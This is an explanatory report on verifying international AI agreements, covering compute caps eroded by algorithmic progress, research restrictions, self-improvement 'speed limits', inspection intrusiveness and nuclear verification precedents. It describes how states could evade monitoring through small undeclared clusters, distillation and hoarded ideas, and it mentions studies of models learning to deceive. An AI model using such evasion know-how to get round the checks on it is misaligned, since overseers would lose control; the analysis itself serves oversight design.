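Hardware limits have one advantage over checks on software, since an update can't add computing power. But the Russian group planned to run its model on a small onboard computer, so a useful limit might have to be very low. The first claim in the table still has some value even though a remote system could give the order to fire, because a weapon that depends on a radio link has a shorter range and an enemy can jam the signal.

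The records in the last row would work much like the logs of a data center. Each weapon would record what it did, and the state would send the verifier hashes of these records in daily or weekly batches, which would hide how many weapons it was operating. The state could open the records after the war, perhaps years later. That would be too late to stop a violation, but a state that expected to have to open its records might be deterred from committing one. The verifier would also need some assurance that the records came from the weapons and that none were missing. It might be able to check the records against a captured drone or its wreckage.

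### What the United Nations decided

Governments have begun discussing rules for autonomous weapons without solving these problems. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a week-long UN conference in Geneva ended on November 21 with a decision to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating rules to limit machines that kill without human control. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) adds that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

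The decision leaves open whether the rules will be binding, so it is unclear whether anyone will have the right to check compliance. In 2025, Harack and colleagues found that states were leaning toward very weak verification, in which each country interprets the rules for itself, sets up its own controls and shows other countries almost nothing. The discussion had also shifted from the technology to whether a weapon stays under a responsible chain of human command, which an inspector can't determine by examining the weapon. A treaty could require more openness, but the talks take place under a convention that decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 members could block a proposal for inspections.

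## Can limits on research and algorithms be checked?

A limit on training compute becomes weaker every year, even if everyone obeys it. Researchers keep finding better training methods and data, so developers need less compute to reach the same performance. This trend is called algorithmic progress. If it continues, models that once required a huge data center will eventually fit under the limit. Governments could keep lowering the limit or restrict the research itself, which is much harder to observe than chips.

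### How fast a limit weakens

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent range from 4.5 to 14.3 months. If it halves every eight months, it halves four and a half times in three years, which reduces it by a factor of about 23. After those three years, a developer that stays just under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could train a model that would have taken 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the agreement began. That is more than twice the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk.

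Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that match older ones with less compute. It found that the compute needed fell between 2-fold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, but the researchers had few data and consider this method quite unreliable. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho's best guess was also 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50, and he warned that his guess might change from one day to the next. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the highest headline figure, though Ho lists the median of its estimates as 16. If the compute needed falls 10-fold a year, then after three years a developer can stay within a fixed limit and train a model that would originally have taken 1,000 times as much compute. At 60-fold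 a year, the factor is more than 200,000.

Researchers also disagree about how much of this progress depends on increasing compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a factor of over 20,000, but Ho points out that this extrapolation goes about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments.

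If the finding holds at large scale, a cap on compute would also slow algorithmic progress, because developers could not use the methods that help only in bigger runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capabilities eventually stop improving if compute stays fixed. But it also suggests that developers under a cap might find methods that make better use of small runs. Small runs would also be the hardest for inspectors to find.

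Better data may explain much of the progress too. One way to get it is distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. In one early case, the student kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities and needed only 3 percent of the compute. Distillation is more useful for catching up with an existing model than for surpassing it, but catching up is enough to get around a limit meant to keep a known dangerous ability out of reach. A ban that covered only algorithms would not cover distillation or other work on data.

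### Why ideas leave few traces

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the second-largest gain it measured came from changing the ratio of model size to training data. A researcher can write such a result in a notebook, or remember it and take it to a new employer.

The experiments behind an idea can also be small. The largest in that study used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which takes a single H100 about 17 minutes at half its top speed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by researchers at MIRI, would start monitoring training runs at 10²² FLOP, ten thousand times as much. It would also allow clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored buildings. A cluster of 16 could run more than 1,300 of these experiments a day.

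However, small experiments do not always predict what works in a large model. Ho quotes a developer of GPT-4.5 who said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Small experiments may still help anyone working in secret. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, looked at public contests to train language models as fast as possible and found that most of the gains in the medium-sized category came from ideas that had already worked in the small one. But even the medium-sized models are tiny compared with commercial ones, so a developer would probably still need a large test before relying on a new method, and inspectors have their best chance of noticing the research during that test.

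### What inspectors could watch

Publications are the easiest evidence to collect, but they have become less informative. In 2020 OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-3 in detail. IFP finds that companies now disclose very little about how they develop models. If papers on training methods stopped appearing in a country, its researchers might have stopped studying those methods or only stopped publishing. An agreement that banned such papers would make the two cases even harder to distinguish.

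Inspectors could also track hiring and job changes. By the draft treaty's estimate, the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that a government might struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret program unnoticed. This is plausible for a large program. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge. Tracking only the 5,000 would miss a gifted graduate student, while tracking all 70,000 would include thousands who change jobs for ordinary reasons. Researchers can also switch to a forbidden topic without changing employer, or move to a country that refuses to cooperate.

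Interviews can reveal what people work on, if they tell the truth. Suppose 20 of the 5,000 belong to a secret project and inspectors interview 500 people at random. The inspectors have about an 88 percent chance of meeting at least one member. If the members have rehearsed their answers and each one interviewed has only a 10 percent chance of revealing the project, the chance of discovering it falls to about 18 percent. The chance is zero if the project employs only people who aren't on the list.

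In a monitored data center, network taps and compute accounting could expose a large experiment that a company had not declared. They would miss experiments run on a few chips elsewhere, and it is hard to infer an experiment's purpose from the amount of compute it used. A thousand short training runs, for example, might be a search for a better algorithm or a study of how models learn to deceive.

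### A proposal to restrict research

The draft treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also cover methods for training models across many small sites and improvements to AI chips and their manufacture. Applied work, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal. An international office would decide which restricted research to monitor and which to prohibit. States would have to prevent anyone from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

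American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics or were working on related ones, and each interviewee's own government could supervise. The officials would also track where these people work and place auditors in organizations whose work is hard to distinguish from restricted research. Whistleblowers could receive asylum.

Inspectors would also check that permitted medium-sized training runs use only approved methods, because a new method would be evidence of forbidden research. This looks like the strongest check, since it relies on records of computation instead of people's honesty. But it detects an idea only when someone uses it in a monitored run, so a state could collect ideas for years and use them all after leaving the agreement.

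The proposal concedes that a project with a few researchers and ordinary hardware might escape detection. Barnett adds that states may refuse to open classified research programs to inspectors. A state without such a program would then have no way to prove that it had none. Deciding which research the treaty covers would also be hard. A faster way to train a model for designing proteins might work equally well for a chatbot, and the international office might have to rule on the method before anyone knew whether it did.

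Others may object that the ban would restrict free inquiry. The closest American precedent is a 1946 law under which information about building atomic weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb but dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the law violates freedom of speech. AI research would be harder to restrict, because so many companies and universities already have the relevant knowledge.

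A government could also misuse a system for tracking researchers. The drafters accept this risk but argue that a handful of people in control of a superintelligent AI would be a far greater threat to freedom. Readers who doubt that anyone will build superintelligent AI soon have little reason to accept that argument. The drafters also mention a milder precedent, the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Voluntary restraint of this kind avoids surveillance, but without surveillance a rival state has little evidence that anyone is complying.

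### When AI does the research

Tracking researchers helps only as long as people do the research. Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI could do their work. Training a leading model may take 10,000 chips or more, but a cluster of only a few chips can run it, so a secret program that used AI to do its research could operate with few employees and little hardware.

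Freezing the number of chips might not stop such research from accelerating. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a company whose chips and human staff stay constant. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI takes over new research tasks fast enough and each chip produces more and more research on the tasks AI already does. The paper expresses each condition as a return that must be greater than 1. For output per chip, this means that doubling all the research done so far more than doubles the research the same chips can do.

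The central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for output per chip. The second is only just high enough for progress to keep accelerating, and its 95 percent range is 0.45 to 2.52. Progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of the simulations. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, which could slow progress. The greatest uncertainty is the speed of algorithmic progress, so governments can't be confident that a freeze on chips would be enough.

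Measuring how much AI already speeds up research is difficult even from inside a company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's assessment of Anthropic this fall. Over 11 weeks, a small team examined performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how the team analyzed the tests. If a treaty banned research that ran more than twice as fast as before, this evidence could not show whether Anthropic had broken it.

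Outsiders know less than AI companies do about how much AI is speeding up AI development. IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speedup as of August 2026, while Anthropic's own tests suggested one. That month, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the private version of the same report called it plausible that the overall figure was above 2. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public tests can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring it takes evidence from inside the companies.

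### Is a model building its successor?

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he recommends 60 to 90 days and may lengthen the company's own wait. He expects even a short delay to keep a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. The wait is voluntary, but Amodei wants legislation to include speed limits on AI that improves itself.

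A verifier checking such a rule first has to know when the wait begins. The developer could register the hash of the finished weights on that day. But a checkpoint from a week earlier may be almost as capable, so the rule would have to cover checkpoints too.

The verifier then has to find out what the model does during the wait. If the rule banned all use, random samples and recomputation could show whether any declared chips had run the new weights. But Anthropic's rule covers only work on capabilities, and developers need to test a new model for safety before they rely on it. A request to make a training program run faster could serve a safety experiment or the next frontier model. Evaluators inside the company could read the request and ask the staff about it, though they might still have to guess its purpose. A rival state would probably have no evaluators there.

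A stricter rule would be easier to check. During the wait, the developer could run the new model only on a closed group of machines, and only test scores could leave them. Inspectors would watch the cables instead of judging the purpose of each request. The developer would lose two weeks of useful work from the model, including help with security. Inspectors would still not detect a copy running on a few undeclared chips.

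A permanent limit on AI-run research would require continuous checks. IFP proposes that the US government first identify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm, and set thresholds for them. IFP also wants companies to publish how they divide their compute, which research tasks they give to AI, how often people review the results, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. These figures would make a sudden change easier to notice. However, IFP would not require companies to publish them, and outsiders could not confirm most of them.

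IFP relies on espionage to check Chinese developers, and recommends that American agencies gather intelligence on laboratory executives, lead researchers and computer systems. It also proposes a consortium, led by CAISI and industry, to develop verification tools and build a data center where every part of the system can be verified. By an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on such tools. IFP expects that a reliable international agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or data center shutdowns.

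## How intrusive would verification have to be?

The checks that reveal the most about AI development also give a rival the best chance to spy. An inspector who interviews engineers may learn whether a company obeys the rules, but also learns how it builds its models. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this conflict between openness and security is the main reason states so seldom limit their weapons, even when an agreement would leave both sides better off.

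### Enough access, but not too much

A state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere, but it refuses because they would also see things the state wants to keep secret. Fear of secret cheating therefore can't fully explain the lack of agreements. An agreement has to give the verifier enough access to be convinced without endangering the state being inspected. If convincing the verifier takes more access than that state can safely allow, the two sides can't reach an agreement that both want.

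In Coe and Vaynman's model, the lowest convincing level depends on how tempting it is to cheat. Leaving aside that future gains count for slightly less than present ones, a state keeps the agreement if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons program succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the verifier notices a program that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit of the agreement, which the cheater loses if the verifier catches it or if the program succeeds and becomes obvious. The cheater gains G from success and gives up k by trying. If, hypothetically, S is 20, G is 100, k is 1 and λ is 10 percent, the verifier needs at least a 39 percent chance of noticing. If λ rises to 15 percent, the verifier needs 65 percent. A state with a strong AI industry could probably cheat faster than one without, so it would have to accept closer monitoring.

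How intrusive verification can safely be depends on what inspectors learn besides whether the other side is complying. If they learn how to disable the other side's data centers, their government may gain more from an attack than from the agreement. The other side can foresee this and will refuse to let the inspectors in.

In this model, if access revealed only whether a side was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because both sides could safely allow perfect monitoring. That is a strong argument for developing checks that produce only a yes or a no. But the model leaves out the cost of restricting civilian activity, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge. For AI, that cost could be large enough to prevent an agreement even with perfect monitoring.

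Iraq's experience after the 1991 Gulf War shows how verification can conflict with a state's security. Inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had concealed Iraq's weapons programs. The same office protected Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, and American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. A state that turns away AI inspectors may likewise be protecting security secrets rather than hiding a violation.

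A country may also want secrecy because it is weak. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen. A country that is behind in AI might refuse inspectors as firmly as the leader. The great powers did agree between the wars to limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can reduce the conflict. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it couldn't accept them on its own territory. It later proposed inspecting only one production site, with a sensor that could recognize a banned missile leaving the factory without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. American officials knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they considered the arrangement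 good enough.

Coe and Vaynman studied three cases, including the whole Cold War rivalry, that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. They chose the cases for variety, so nobody can infer from them how often the conflict between transparency and security prevents agreements in general.

### What makes a technology hard to limit

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains why the conflict between verification and secrecy is worse for some technologies than for others. Almost every military technology is *dual-use*, meaning that it also has peaceful uses, so the paper compares technologies on two other properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. When they look alike, the verifier needs more access. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology.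 The more widely it is used, the more inspectors see that has nothing to do with the agreement.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognize** | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements with a mix of checks | Warships, aircraft, tanks: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognize** | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, satellites after 1970, drones after 2006: no agreements |

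Civilian and military nuclear programs are hard to tell apart because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. States still accepted inspections because an inspector at a reactor learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials did worry in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but only secrets about nuclear technology.

A technology can also move from one group to another. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, when Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos and the space rockets had become larger, so the United States stopped demanding inspections. Coe and Vaynman instead credited better spy satellites for the agreements that followed. The satellites and the clearer differences between missiles and space rockets probably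 both helped.

By contrast, three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviet Union wanted a ban on these weapons to include the American Space Shuttle. By 1984, satellites also supported many military and commercial activities, and the Reagan administration warned in a report that year that inspections could reveal too much about them.

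Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies over 29 periods and found strong support for their theory in 23. However, they graded the technologies and the outcomes themselves. Only five cases fall into the "dead zone", their name for the group with the worst prospects. One of these is motor vehicles, which states may never have wanted to limit. Another is biotechnology, where states did reach an agreement, but without a system for verifying it.

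"Dual Use Deception", a 2023 paper by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, predicts that AI will fall into a "dead zone", where inspections thorough enough to catch violations would reveal too many other secrets for states to accept them. Military AI will probably look like civilian AI, with differences only in the code, and states will refuse to show that code to anyone because so many weapons and products will depend on AI. The paper suggests restricting what states do with such technologies instead of what they possess. The verifier would then look for the effects of an action, but would find a violation only after the damage was done.

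### Chips, training runs and uses

This prediction covers AI as a whole, but the parts of AI differ. Many proposed rules, such as limits on the number of chips or the size of training runs, also apply to both military and civilian work, so inspectors only have to tell permitted from forbidden activity.

Inspectors can recognize and count chips, as they can warships, without knowing what they are used for. But chips are in use throughout the economy and increasingly in the armed forces, and a few racks of them are much easier to hide than a battleship. Harack and colleagues also note that the most powerful consumer graphics chips are nearly as capable as specialized AI chips, which makes it harder to decide what to count.

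Large training runs are closer to nuclear technology. Few organizations can carry them out, and the buildings they require are conspicuous, but inspectors have to look inside to learn how large a run is. The same cluster may also do military or intelligence work, so a visit could reveal much more than a visit to a reactor. States can reduce this risk themselves. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment. A state could also reserve some clusters for civilian training, much as the superpowers separated missiles from space rockets.

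Uses of AI fit the prediction best, because an armed drone or a request to a model can look the same whether or not the rules allow it. To tell the difference, an inspector would have to examine weapons software or read private messages.

### What inspectors could learn

Verification could expose customers' secrets as well as model weights and algorithms. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that assesses whether an employee is fit for work. Anyone who checks the assessment may see the employee's private information.

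Governments also have secrets to protect. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that records of chip use could show how quickly a state can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Harack and colleagues add that armed forces that depend on AI chips will not want a rival to know where all the chips are, because the rival could use that information to target them.

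Visitors can also tamper with equipment. In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, Shah and Feldman (2026) warn that a technician with regular access could plant a listening device or replace a part with one that sends out data. Their warning is about data centers where rival companies rent space side by side, as they do in more than 90 percent of public data centers. An escorted inspector would have fewer opportunities than such a technician. Shah and Feldman also show that American and Chinese companies already operate in the same buildings, sometimes without knowing it, because landlords rarely disclose their other tenants.

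The table ranks the main checks roughly from least to most revealing.

| Check | What the verifier is meant to learn | What a spy might also gain |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Location, size and cooling of large sites | Little that the rival couldn't see without an agreement |
| Chip registry and location checks | Number, type and location of chips | A list of targets, including small sites |
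| Power meters and traffic limits | Whether large training runs are under way | Timing of new models, spare capacity |
| Network taps and recomputation in a sealed room | Whether sampled work matches the declaration | Weights, training data and customers' messages, if the security fails |
| Inspection visits | Equipment and selected records | Weak points in security, a chance to plant devices |
| Interviews with staff | Who works on what | Algorithms, research plans, people to recruit as spies |
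| Resident inspectors | Daily work, internal requests, safety procedures | Most of the above, for as long as they stay |

The sealed room's place in this ranking is debatable. It reveals less than a power meter if it works, but the owner could lose the whole model if it fails. A state that doubts the room's security might prefer an escorted visitor with a notebook. Rankings like this also depend heavily on judgment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) sorts 28 checks partly by how much they intrude on privacy, but describes its assessment as informal.

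More intrusive checks don't always provide more assurance. An inspector who lives at a declared data center for a year learns nothing about an undeclared one, which a satellite might find. The access a verifier needs depends on the rule. Records, counts and cameras may be enough to verify a limit on the number of chips. Verifying a limit on the size of training runs would also require meters and taps at large sites. Rules about training data or uses require access to content, by people or by computers that both sides trust.

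Negotiators can also limit how often inspectors get involved. Harack and colleagues suggest that computers could do the routine checks, with inspectors stepping in only when the results are unclear. Some checks could wait until the information is less sensitive, although a delay also gives a violator more time. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, finds some tendency for riskier weapons to receive more oversight in past arms control. It concludes that AI rules are most feasible if they rely on many light checks instead of very intrusive ones.

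Politics also affects how much verification rivals choose. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that a change of leader or social unrest can make rivals more willing to sign an agreement. Those that previously relied on informal understandings tend to choose light monitoring, while those that expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification. If this applies to AI, rivals could accept a technical proposal they had rejected a year earlier.

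### Better analysis, more exposure

Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, says that better sensors and AI analysis let verifiers learn more from satellite images and other remote measurements, but argues that the same analysis also extracts more secrets from data that look harmless.

Suppose a company reports each week what share of its 100,000 chips is training a declared model. If nearly all of them train for 90 days and each does 10¹⁵ operations a second, the run takes about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A rival that sees the reports can estimate this total and see when the run ended, so it can guess how powerful the next model will be and when it will come out. Daley adds that a rival can combine the reports with power data, satellite images and job advertisements, and can store everything to analyze later with better AI. A government therefore has to consider what future systems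 might discover in today's reports.

Daley expects a vicious circle in which a state that fears exposure shares less data, its rival becomes less certain of compliance and asks for more access, and the first state becomes even more afraid. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach. The superpowers had a similar dispute over inspections in their 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban.

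This is possible, but Daley doesn't show that it is likely. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis lowers both the access a verifier needs and the access a prover can safely allow. Agreement becomes harder only if the safe level falls faster than the needed level, and Daley measures neither. Rivals could also learn some secrets without an agreement, since intelligence agencies can already analyze satellite images and job advertisements. An inspection does no further harm by revealing a secret that a rival already knows.

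Daley's remedy, which he calls filterability, is to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected party check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. In the example, the company could replace its 52 weekly figures with four quarterly reports on whether any run exceeded the limit. The rival would learn much less about the company's plans, but a violation might continue for three months before the next report. Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but says it is still conjecture that filtering would work against a hostile state.

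### What privacy-preserving computing can do so far

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic. If computers could prove that they had followed the rules without revealing anything else, openness and security would no longer conflict. They propose two ways to come close to this, both of which check hashed records in a neutral data center, much like Cankaya's sealed room. The hashes would come either from the chips' own security features or from devices on the network. They think the network devices could be ready after as little as several months of focused work, whereas new chip features would take years. But they acknowledge that the cost and difficulty of installing such devices at scale are unknown.

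One proposal is meant to protect locations as well. A state could put its chips in containers that inspectors examine and seal, then move the containers to secret places while the monitoring equipment keeps reporting. The verifier would know what the chips were doing but not where they were.

Parts of this approach already work in commercial services. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs language models in an enclave and lets anyone verify which versions it has approved. As in Google's double-blind test, users must trust the chip makers, which rival states may be unwilling to do.

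Protecting a large training run this way is much harder. Pour Demain's experiment with enclaves used eight chips, while the biggest training runs use many thousands. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* warns that encrypting the data can slow training substantially. It also notes that a finished model can reveal some of its training data, even if nothing leaked during training.

Zero-knowledge proofs would require less trust in hardware, and they are improving. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that newer systems can prove a model's whole answer at once instead of one word at a time. Other systems can combine the proofs of many training steps into a single certificate, and developers have started with fine-tuning methods that change only a small added part of the model. But *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that proofs of inference for the most advanced models are still orders of magnitude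 too expensive for commercial use, and that none of the four vendors it examined sells such a system. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* cites mathematical limits on how quickly anyone can check a computation that consults an outside source, even when nothing has to remain secret.

Researchers have shown that two parties can check some limited claims without exchanging their secrets, but they have not shown this for a full-scale training run between governments that distrust each other's hardware and have specialists trying to break the system. To find machines that produce no proofs, a verifier would still need satellite images, chip records and people willing to talk. Collecting this evidence would also reveal information about locations and staff.

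## How much confidence is enough, and how fast must cheating be found?

No check on AI development catches every violation, so governments that want an agreement have to decide how much doubt they can accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered the United States three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Inspections mattered because earthquake sensors couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Each government had made a political judgment about the remaining risk, and Daley points out that neither number came from a seismologist. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

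### From "adequate" to "effective"

American officials applied a standard of adequate verification in the debate over SALT II, a 1979 treaty to limit American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. In 1978 the Carter administration conceded that some Soviet cheating might go unnoticed, but said it would discover, in time to respond, any violation large enough to change the nuclear balance. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* objected that a treaty would have much worse prospects in Congress if the Soviet Union could admittedly evade even part of it.

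In the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), the researchers Milburn and Watman call verification adequate if the chance of timely discovery is high enough to deter a significant violation. This standard lets a verifier overlook small breaches, because the aim is to keep the treaty's benefits, not to win legal arguments. Milburn and Watman thought even mediocre monitoring would be enough, because a new weapon has to go through development, testing, production and deployment. If the United States had only a 50 percent chance of noticing each stage, the Soviet Union would have about a 6 percent chance (0.5⁴) of getting through all four undetected. This calculation assumes the four chances are independent, but a state that can hide its tests is probably also good at hiding its factories.

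The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" with "effective" verification and put more emphasis on on-site inspection. Dewey (1987) defended the change in *The Verification Issue*. The older standard was based on the assumptions that the mere possibility of detection would deter violations and that any undetected cheating would be too small to matter. Dewey's main counterexample is a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that violated a 1972 treaty on missile defenses. American intelligence missed it for about 18 months because nobody was looking for it there, and after the discovery American officials argued about how to respond. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and corrected it, so the case is weaker evidence against the older standard than it seemed in 1987.

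The new standard resembled the old one. The negotiator Paul Nitze told the Senate in 1988 that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Secretary of State James Baker later made the standard stricter by requiring that verification also detect patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk. Ford (2009), in *FMCT Verification*, calls the two requirements together the closest thing to an official test.

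*The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a case where the difference matters. The United States found that in 2024 Russia may have slightly exceeded the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads under New START, which has since expired. A few extra warheads would hardly have changed the balance, so they would pass Nitze's test. James Baker's test would also require the United States to know whether they were part of a pattern.

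Krass (1985), in a book for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, argues that these disputes are really about military doctrine. Small violations seem harmless to people who think a slight advantage means little when both sides have thousands of weapons, and alarming to people who think even a slight advantage is useful. Three American administrations reported good Soviet compliance with the SALT agreements, but the Reagan administration rejected that conclusion on the same evidence. Krass prefers the older standard and warns that a system designed to catch everything will produce so many ambiguous findings that it undermines confidence in the treaty.

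Opponents of an agreement can also exploit real technical uncertainty. In the nuclear test-ban debate, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but nobody knew how practical it was. Daley expects similar arguments about AI, in which opponents present every conceivable way of hiding a training run as proof that an agreement is unverifiable. As a partial remedy, he proposes that, before their negotiating positions harden, states jointly test what the monitoring equipment can detect. Scientists did this for the test ban, but it took two decades.

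How large a violation must be to matter also depends on existing arsenals. Ford gives the example of China, which had perhaps 200 to 300 nuclear weapons in 2009. Secretly making material for another 30 would not have upset the strategic balance, but one or two weapons would matter a great deal in a country that had none. For a similar reason, the National Institute for Public Policy (2021) argued that a treaty covering China and small, mobile weapons would need a higher standard than New START.

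The same reasoning applies to AI. If two countries have similar models and progress is gradual, a secret training run that puts one of them a few months ahead may be no more serious than China's 30 extra weapons. But if both have agreed not to build a kind of system that nobody has yet, the first violation could be like the first bomb in a disarmed world. Governments that disagree about which situation they are in will disagree about what counts as adequate verification.

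### How nuclear inspectors put numbers on it

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the numerical goals that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets for its inspections. Mauricio Baker later led the study of six verification layers for AI. The last column of the table gives a possible equivalent of each measure in an AI agreement.

| Measure | Nuclear safeguards | Possible AI counterpart |
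|---|---|---|
| Significant quantity: the smallest diversion that inspectors must be able to catch | Roughly enough for one weapon: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | Enough hidden compute to train a prohibited model |
| Timeliness goal: how soon they must catch it | One, three or twelve months, depending on the material | Early enough to respond before the run ends |
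| Detection probability | 90 to 95 percent for the most sensitive material | The chance of catching a run of that size in time |

The IAEA settled for 90 to 95 percent confidence because each additional measurement adds less certainty. Its inspectors take quick, rough measurements of many containers to detect whether a state has taken a lot of material from a few of them, and more sensitive measurements of a random sample to detect whether it has taken a little from many. An AI verifier could similarly put power meters at every large site and recompute a small sample of the work.

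Critics say a skilled state could build a bomb with between a half and an eighth of the IAEA's significant quantity. They also consider the timeliness goals outdated, because modern plants enrich uranium much faster than those that existed when the agency set them. Comparable numbers for AI would become outdated even faster, since algorithmic progress keeps reducing the compute needed for a given model. An agreement would need a schedule for revising these numbers.

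### What the nuclear record shows

Baker looked for known failures in three areas: stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, limiting American and Russian arsenals, and banning nuclear tests. The strongest widely used system in each area had no known major failure. In roughly 50 years, no state had tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. The sensors built for the nuclear test ban detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

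Weaker nuclear safeguards failed in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, which all built secret facilities while inspectors were checking the declared ones. After Iraq's program was discovered, governments negotiated Additional Protocols, which give inspectors much wider access, including to undeclared sites. The IAEA still depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to decide where to look. An AI verifier that watched only declared data centers would have the same weakness as the early safeguards.

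This record is encouraging but contains very few tests. A network with only a 61 percent chance of detecting each explosion would still detect six in a row about 5 percent of the time. The physics of explosions is a better reason to trust the sensors than their perfect record. The Additional Protocols have barely been tested. Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapons program under one, and the IAEA found signs of undeclared activity there.

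A successful violation might also have remained secret. Baker thinks this is unlikely to have happened often, because states usually want others to know that they have nuclear weapons, for deterrence or prestige. That argument is weaker for AI, because a state could use a secret model for research or hacking for years and benefit more if nobody knew about it.

Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the main challenges of verifying AI training would be no harder than those nuclear inspectors have managed. States would need ways to inspect AI hardware without exposing secrets, and a limited first system they could quickly expand. All the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. But about 25 years passed between the first comprehensive safeguards and the Additional Protocols, and an AI agreement would probably have to correct its mistakes much faster.

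### When the risk of detection is enough

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 111-6* (2010), on New START, points out that Nitze's definition leaves out deterrence, even though the best verification keeps a state from trying to cheat.

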